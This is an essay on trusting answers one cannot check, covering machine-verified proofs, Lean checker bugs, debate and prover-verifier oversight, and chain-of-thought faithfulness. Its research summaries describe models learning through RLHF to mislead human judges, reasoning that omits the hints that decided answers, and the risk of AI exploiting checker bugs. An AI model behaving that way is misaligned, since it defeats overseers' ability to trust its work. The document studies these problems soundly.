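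The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew a more radical conclusion in 1979. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Traditionally, proofs have convinced people, and people have been able to survey them and to write them out formally.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because nobody could check the computer's part by hand in a lifetime.
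3. People's confidence in that part rests on empirical facts about computers and how well they work.
4. So the proof relies on an experiment, and mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience, with the kind of risk of error that experiments carry.

Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* if it rests on reasoning alone and *a posteriori* if it rests on experience. Tymoczko thought that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical result people knew *a posteriori*, and that the idea of a proof had to change for the theorem to count as proved.

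Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a good mathematician's argument doesn't become a new kind of argument when some people, or even all people, can't follow it. This seems right about proofs, but it doesn't settle how people know that a proof exists. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker raised a stronger objection to Tymoczko's case, pointing out that calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who multiplies Cole's factors by hand relies on their own record of careful arithmetic, so if the four-colour proof involves an experiment, so does much older mathematics. Dag Prawitz accepted that people know the theorem *a posteriori* but denied that this makes it doubtful, because a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

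Later events mostly favoured Tymoczko's critics. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the proof, but Appel and Haken showed that it didn't affect the result. By 2005 mathematicians had a formal version in Coq, an older proof checker similar to Lean. In *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on such programs, compares formal proofs with Tymoczko's three traditional features. He notes that these proofs are formal by definition, that people can survey some of them, and that it is usually harder to get a proof past a machine's checks than to convince mathematicians.

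In practice, many people know the theorem by testimony. In *the four color theorem* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming. He also wrote that someone like Haken "deserves to be right," because Haken had insisted that earlier mathematicians did four-fifths of the work.

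### Letting a computer do the reasoning

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that Appel and Haken knew their theorem *a priori* after all. His argument starts from memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember proving an earlier step. They don't test their memory before going on, or treat the recollection as experimental evidence that the step is true. They rely on the earlier reasoning, preserved in memory. Burge thought people are entitled to rely on memory this way unless they have a reason to doubt it.

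Burge extended this to computers that carry out people's reasoning. Appel and Haken understood how their program tested each configuration. It did what they would have done by hand, only much faster. They had to test the program to learn whether it worked, just as people learn from experience whether their memories are reliable. But in Burge's view, their grounds for believing the theorem were the mathematical reasoning itself. A fault in the computer could have undermined those grounds, which shows that *a priori* knowledge need not be infallible.

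This defence doesn't cover a language model's unsupported answers. Suppose Appel and Haken had asked a model about each of the 1,834 configurations, and it had answered every time that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain it. Nobody could say what reasoning the model had done for them, so they could judge it only by its record. Even 300 correct answers out of 300 would not be nearly enough. At an error rate of 1%, they should expect about 18 mistakes in 1,834 answers, and a single mistake could ruin the proof. At 0.1%, the chance that every answer was right would still be only about 16%.

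Burge's argument does cover a formal proof written by a language model, as long as the proof checker is sound. People can understand what the checker does with each line even when there are too many lines to read, so it carries out their reasoning in the same sense as Appel and Haken's program. They can therefore know the theorem without any record of the model's reliability, even though nobody can follow how the model found the proof. This holds even for questions harder than any the model has been tested on, because the checker tests the proof directly.

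### Answers and solutions

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks that reliability alone is not enough for knowledge, which also requires reasons a person can reflect on. Language models reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, but they do not have such reasons themselves. Hila does allow for people who don't have the basis for a claim, as long as they consistently evaluate how reliable their sources are. This is fairly close to Durán and Formanek's view. Someone who has checked 300 routine answers before asking another routine question seems to meet Hila's condition, unlike someone who has never checked any.

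Hila's description of language models fits the models of 2024 better than those of 2026, because no person had established the Riemann hypothesis before Claude helped to prove it. This makes Hila's worry more serious in one way. When a model repeats a textbook fact, somebody usually has reflective reasons for it, but on 20 November nobody had them for the whole Riemann proof.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof has ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to other experts and use in further work. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of its ideas. Now a proof can be logical without being intelligible. In August 2026, for example,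 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used language models to prove that the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids without friction, can produce a singularity. Scientific American reported that they verified the proof in Lean, but that Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a mathematical solution must be both logical and intelligible. Intelligible ideas alone are not enough for them, because a brilliant argument with gaps can delay a field for years while others wait for the details. By this standard, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 was an answer but not yet a solution. They note that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the problem, wants a proof because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*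 (2026), they extend the criticism to the Riemann hypothesis. They stress that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on testimony, because in principle they can go through the proof themselves.

That last point is a weaker objection to machine proofs than it may seem. Anyone with a suitable computer can run Lean on the Riemann code, and dozens of people did, so they didn't have to take Alpöge's word for it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, adds that mathematicians have long boasted of a standard they don't follow. David Hilbert set out this standard, which in effect requires a formal proof, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted a paper written that way.

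The four-colour theorem is a harder case for De Toffoli and Duede. The consultant John D. Cook writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) that everyone accepts the theorem but nobody has found a proof that shows a reader why four colours are enough. Mathematicians still say that Appel and Haken solved the problem. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that this problem, too, has been answered but not solved, but then their standard is stricter than the one mathematicians normally use. As E. R. Swart argued in 1980, if the four-colour proof explains nothing, then neither does any other proof that checks every case.

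De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof secures certainty, so their verdict is best read as a claim about what mathematicians still want, not as a denial that mathematicians know the results. Mathematicians can also find the missing ideas later without changing what anyone knows to be true. They still lack those ideas for the four-colour theorem after fifty years, but Liu and Holtz were explaining parts of the Riemann proof within two weeks.

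## How can a person judge an answer they could not have produced?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with Cole's factors, but sometimes the evidence is too long for a person to check. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give the example of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² share a colour. A computer settled it in 2016 with about 200 terabytes of evidence, which takes a modern computing cluster about two days to check. People can leave the checking to the cluster, but they still have to know what question the evidence answers. In formal mathematics, someone has to understand the statement of the theorem.

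### Reading the statement

Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard explained how to judge a machine-made proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. He asks four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
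4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

Computers can largely handle the last three, but the first needs someone who can read Lean and knows the mathematics. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. He gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this statement, but it still compiles the statement itself, since a claim can be written down without being proved.

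For the Riemann release, a person has about twenty lines to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the effect of removing a clause from them. One of the theorems is that, for every Dirichlet L-function, any zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

If someone changed "greater than 0" to "at least 0", the statement would be false, so no sound checker could accept a proof of it. One of these L-functions is the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 2^(−*s*), and that factor is zero at *s* = 0 and at about 9.06*i*, both of which have real part 0.

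Suppose someone typed a 1 in place of the 0. The theorem would then be about numbers whose real part is both greater than 1 and less than 1. No such numbers exist, so the statement would be true whatever it claimed about them, and a line or two of Lean would prove it. Someone could still name it the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and every checker would accept it. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* call such statements vacuous.

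These two typing errors differ in how easily people notice them. A mistake that makes a statement too strong is usually noticed because nobody can prove the statement, whereas one that makes it too weak only makes the proof easier. Training a model to produce proofs that Lean accepts could therefore also reward it for weakening statements.

Even experts can miss details. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but functions in Lean have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician David Loeffler first announced did not exclude *s* = 1, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. If the assigned value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Mathlib now excludes *s* = 1, but someone had to check that the assigned value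 isn't 0 to know that the exclusion makes no logical difference.

The meaning of a statement also depends on definitions stored elsewhere. Alpöge's release and Sernau's shorter version contain the same file of statements but use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found the top-level definitions unchanged and some lower-level ones different, and that he had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. Nobody has suggested that the difference matters here.

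The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case, because Mathlib already had the definitions and experts had gone over them. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code, Xena reports. AxiomMath's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, has about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the proof itself is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out any of the groups, because the theorem would then be false and have no valid proof. But if they let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal the error.

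A reader can find some gaps without looking this closely. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its October theorems, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw a paper with a Lean file attached could easily assume that it did.

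A written proof can be wrong even if the formal statement is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people tend to confuse. In the first, an AI system has a correct formal statement and a written argument, and has to produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate the written argument faithfully. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but the system may have replaced a bad argument with a good one without indicating the change.

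They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The mistranslations they found in practice are more worrying, because the proof concerns the worst case, and mathematicians resolve ambiguities every day by asking each other what they meant. Torres notes that Alpöge's release avoided the problem because it had no written proof.

### Running the code and comparing the statements

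In principle anyone can check a formal proof by compiling it, but a very long proof can require a very large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

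Code that compiles may still prove something other than what it appears to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's notation is flexible enough that a user could redefine the natural numbers and "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the theorem and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Sutherland found that 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, and that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

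### Can the checker be wrong?

With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture and published it on 25 July 2026. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, and keep going, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

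The disproof was wrong. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported it. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one expression in a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did inspect it, but a different missing check let the bad expression through. De Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

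In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and he compared independent checking to towing a spare car that then breaks down too. De Moura thinks that independent checking still works, because it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. Nanoda's developers had also fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda should have rejected the proof. Both are right about the episode. A second checker helps, but much less against a system that is searching for proofs both checkers will accept than against an honest mistake.

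AI systems are good at finding such bugs. In the same month, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find another, which could have let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), this bug did not affect the recommended way of checking proofs from untrusted sources.

### How far to trust Lean

Thomas Hales, who led a project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he recalls that the Kepler project took about 20 years of combined work and produced about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People knew what was in the Kepler code because they wrote it, whereas nearly all the trust in the newer proofs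 has to rest on the checker.

Hales has few worries about Lean's underlying logic. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinities. So mathematicians who trust set theory and those assumptions have good reason to trust the logic. He worries more about the software. A Chinese press report, Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), describes his sharpest question. AI systems have already helped search Lean's kernel for bugs, so how could anyone show that they left no hidden flaw or back door?

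Replacing the kernel with a better one leaves the same problem, because something has to verify the new one. Yu and Jia trace the problem further down, to the compiler that turns the checker's code into machine instructions and to the operating system and chip the checker runs on. In 1994, a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor caused it to get some divisions wrong. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler can corrupt even a program whose own code is flawless.

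Lean's developers have responded with checkers that have themselves been the subject of proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Lean's compiler could still introduce a fault, so the developers used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well.

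This checking is somewhat circular, because Claude helped to find the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency. Claude wrote these under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An accidental error is still very unlikely to get past several programs that different people wrote in different languages. Using several checkers does less to rule out deliberate deception, though there is no sign of any. The Lean and Mathlib communities reduced that risk by running the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

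In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he accepts Lean-verified results but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. "Appeal to authority" fits people who have only read the announcement quite well, but it fits less well for someone who has read the twenty lines and run a checker.

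### When no program can check the answer

Most questions cannot be stated formally, including whether a medical summary is accurate or a business plan is sound. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a strong model's answer easier for a weaker judge to assess.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two copies of a model argue for different answers while a person judges who wins. Suppose they disagree about the total of 1,024 figures, and the judge has no time to add them up. One debater states the total and the totals of the two halves. If the overall total is wrong, either the halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see at once, or the total of at least one half is wrong. The other debater picks a half whose total is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, the judge has done ten small additions instead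 of more than a thousand, and the debaters are arguing about a single figure, which the judge can look up.

In theory, a debate between perfect debaters could help a judge settle questions far beyond what the judge could check alone. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

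Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories the judges could not read. Two copies of a stronger model that had read the story argued for opposite answers, using quotations verified by a tool. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, up from 60% without help. When weaker models were the judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

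These judges lacked information, though, and a debater could supply it by quoting the story. A person who can't follow a proof usually has the whole text already. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the judge couldn't see the relevant text, debate worked better than having the judge answer alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, as in mathematics and programming, the results were mixed.

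Two papers from 2025 reported similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their judgements were about 10% more accurate overall after a debate between two AI advisers than after a discussion with one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often a weaker system can successfully oversee a much stronger one. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, they estimated a success rate of 52% for debate and no more than 14% for the three other games they studied. The models in all these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

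Debate also has a theoretical weakness. In a long argument, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a mistake so well that nobody can say which step contains it, whereas in the example of the sum, the honest debater can always find the half that is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate in which the honest side can win without doing much more computation than its opponent. The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, roughly meaning that tiny changes in how likely each step is would not change the conclusion.

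### Training answers to be easier to check

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a large model to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, the large model earned rewards when the small model accepted its correct solutions, and as a "sneaky" prover, when the small model accepted its wrong ones. Over many rounds, the small model became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became clearer. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although they had played no part in the training.

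OpenAI researchers found that when they rewarded a large model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow. They reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these highly optimised solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. However, training for legibility improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

Rewarding a model for human approval can make its wrong answers harder to detect. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains models to give answers people rate highly. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved of its answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted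 rose from 41% to 65% for questions about a long text, and from 30% to 48% for programming problems. The model had learned to produce more convincing arguments and programs whose faults were harder to spot, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

Kirchner and colleagues avoided this partly by training their checker on wrong solutions designed to fool it, and by already knowing the right answers. Both are much harder when nobody can answer the question. So a person who finds a model's argument clear should also ask what the developers rewarded during training, although companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to know.

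### Asking a second model

People who can't judge an answer themselves often ask another model to check it. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same errors.

Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But suppose half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot. Out of 1,000 errors, both models miss the 50 in the blind spot. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, and if those misses are independent, they have about 50 × 50 / 950 = 2.6 in common. About 53 errors, or 5.3%, get past both. Adding a third model with the same blind spot hardly helps, because it misses the same 50 errors.

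| Models checking | Errors missed out of 1,000, if independent | Errors missed out of 1,000, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 53 |
| Three | 1 | 50 |

Real models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study tested how models answer questions rather than how they review each other's work, so it doesn't measure how large the shared blind spot is when one model checks another. Its results still make 1% look far too optimistic.

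The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he gives promising arguments to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong, and then reads the arguments critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as independent confirmation, but he says their objections often save him time. He also thinks people should keep auditing a model that has done well, because it may behave differently after an update or on a new subject.

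Idrissi's practice makes sense because an objection is often much easier to check than the argument it is about. If a model claims that step 40 of a proof divides by zero, a person can check step 40 whether or not the model is reliable. When readers used AI models to find problems in Masullo's 940-page draft, experts could examine each problem on its own. If the models had found nothing wrong, the experts would have learned much less, because they would have had no particular page to check.

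## Does a model's explanation give understanding or only the feeling of it?

People who can't judge an answer often ask the model to explain it, but even a right answer can come with a bad explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used a question that asks what two carts have in common immediately after a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correctly chose velocity, which the carts share because they are stuck together. When the researchers asked for a short, confident explanation, it wrote that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false. Momentum, or mass times velocity, is conserved. If the first cart arrives at 4 metres per second, the pair moves off at 3, because 1.5 × 4 = 2 × 3.

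This explanation can't have been how the model reached its answer, because the researchers recorded the answer before asking for reasons. A reader who finds it convincing will also feel that they understand collisions when they don't. These two failures are independent, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning, and people can learn a great deal from an explanation unrelated to how the model found its answer.

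### Is the stated reasoning the reasoning used?

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. They can't tell whether it is faithful by reading it, so they change something and see what happens to the answer.

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A). If the model switches to (A), the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

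*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only about 28.6% of their final answers. So a user who reads only the final answer will usually not find out that a hint decided it.

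*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written that its recent models used hints too rarely for this kind of test to work, but all thirty sometimes followed wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them more often than most and rarely mentioned them. Models were also less likely to acknowledge correct hints than wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second try without help. When the author removed the questions where this happened, the gap was 19 points.

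All these percentages depend on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In the Redwood tests, an older Claude model found much less faithfulness than a newer one when both judged the same transcripts. For the newest models, companies release only a summary of the reasoning, which could omit an acknowledgement that the full reasoning contains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that a model may leave out a cue because its reasoning is incomplete, which differs from giving a false account.

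Anthropic considers Opus 4.8's written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is compatible with the hint results, because a model's reasoning can match what it does next and still leave out part of what caused the behavior.

### Do the written steps matter?

Hints can show that a model has left something out. To test whether the steps it does write have any effect, researchers can delete a step, or insert a mistake and see whether the model carries on from it, which is the method used in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimates how often models' answers depend on a given step. On school mathematics problems, the figure was 91–93% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, 54% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and under 18% for general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

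A low figure means that the written steps may not have produced the answer, even if they are correct. Someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 can write out the long multiplication correctly, but would give the same answer without it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it without saying so. A model might write that 7 × 8 is 54 and then continue as if it had written 56, which means that some of its computation must have happened outside the written steps.

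Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual reasoning steps in small Qwen models. They restarted a model many times from just before and just after a step, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should look for it. This had no effect the first time, but the second time the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and its chance of reaching the original answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

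The two steps look equally important on the page. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Often the steps could add little. In thinking mode, 61% of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to end in the right answer from the first step onwards.

Users can try another of the researchers' tests themselves by changing whatever the model gave as the deciding factor. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their descriptions of themselves, describes this test. If a model's explanation for ruling out an infection is that the patient had no fever, a user can add a fever and ask again. If the answer and the confidence stay the same, the missing fever probably didn't decide the answer.

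### When the model's route doesn't matter

Students learn from textbook proofs even though these rarely record how anyone found the theorem. Similarly, readers of Liu's written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis don't need to know what happened inside Claude, because the proof gives reasons why the hypothesis is true, and they can judge those reasons directly.

Faithfulness matters more when the explanation is not a complete argument. Suppose a doctor suggests a diagnosis to a model, which agrees and lists four symptoms that fit. Even if the doctor confirms all four, the model may have agreed only because the doctor suggested the diagnosis, and then picked symptoms to match. The doctor would then be wrong to treat its answer as an independent second opinion.

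An explanation can also be wrong about the world even when the advice is good. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings to make programs run faster. Their choices worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations named the right mechanism. When the models tuned the training of machine-learning systems, whose workings were easier to observe, their explanations were right more often than their choices worked, by about the same margin. These are only two tasks, and the statistical uncertainty is large. Still, a user who learned from the first set of explanations would have picked up settings that worked and false beliefs about why programs run fast.

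### The feeling of understanding

People overestimated their understanding long before language models existed. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people feel they know how things like bicycles and zips work, but become much less confident when asked to explain them in detail. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts their work and describes a similar result for AI by Chromik and colleagues. People who had read explanations of how an AI system made decisions felt they understood it, but they were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

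In a 2024 Nature paper, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett applied the idea to science, warning that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They described two further illusions. Scientists may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think a tool's output reflects no point of view when it reflects one that comes from the tool's data and makers.

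This was a warning about what could happen, not a measurement. The illusion is not inevitable, since Alpöge said openly that he hadn't mastered large parts of his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to feel that you understand 17 million lines of uncommented code, but a clear two-page summary of the same proof is more likely to give that feeling.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses "Epistemia" to mean the feeling of knowing without the work of judging. It bases this idea on the contested view that language models only continue text and never form a model of the world. That view fits poorly with the mathematical work language models did in 2026. But the feeling doesn't depend on the view being right, since readers can mistake the ease of following a text for understanding, whether or not its source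 understood anything.

Some studies measure only how much people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of charts that show how other AI systems reach decisions. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.26 points, largely because they felt they understood more. These ratings alone can't show whether people understood the charts better or only thought they did.

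Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with whether those answers were correct. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In one experiment, the explanations came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. The longest were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model.

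Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, people rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none; guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, which used ordinary explanations, the figure was about 59–60% for people's ratings and 75–78% for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations mostly didn't convey it. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers selected explanations whose stated confidence matched the probabilities.

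The models in this study are old, and most participants knew little about the subjects. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers should test people who know enough to engage with an explanation but not enough to verify the answer. Such people might do better than Steyvers and colleagues' participants, because they could notice an error in an explanation, such as a claim that velocity is conserved.

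People can also overestimate their own performance when the model is helping them. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which ChatGPT users thought they had answered about 17 of 20 questions correctly. They got about 13 right, roughly three more than people who had taken the test earlier without AI.

### How much people learn

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared language models with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice to a friend. Hedrih reports that people who used ChatGPT's summaries spent less time learning and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original (*Learning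 from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 2026).

Because ChatGPT might have shown people less varied information, the second experiment gave 1,979 people the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary. The summary still led to shallower knowledge. Adding web links to the summaries didn't help. According to Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, people who had already read a summary weren't motivated to look at the sources. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that in another experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from rated the advice based on language models as less helpful and less trustworthy.

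The people who used language models also said they had learned less, so they were not under an illusion of understanding. The advice people wrote is an indirect measure of what they knew, because someone paid to write to an imaginary friend may know much more about vegetables than they take the time to write down.

Two experiments from 2026 tested people's knowledge instead, with different results. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people learned about an assigned topic with either ChatGPT or Google and then took a test. The ChatGPT group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The published figures suggest that the significance test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. The Google group did significantly better on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned, including one on interpreting a nutrition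 label. That fits Melumad and Yun's theory, although testing each question separately makes it more likely that one or two will differ by chance.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates in supervised sessions learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, then took tests without any help. Access to AI hardly improved their essays, but it raised their test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gain in test scores was still there a week later.

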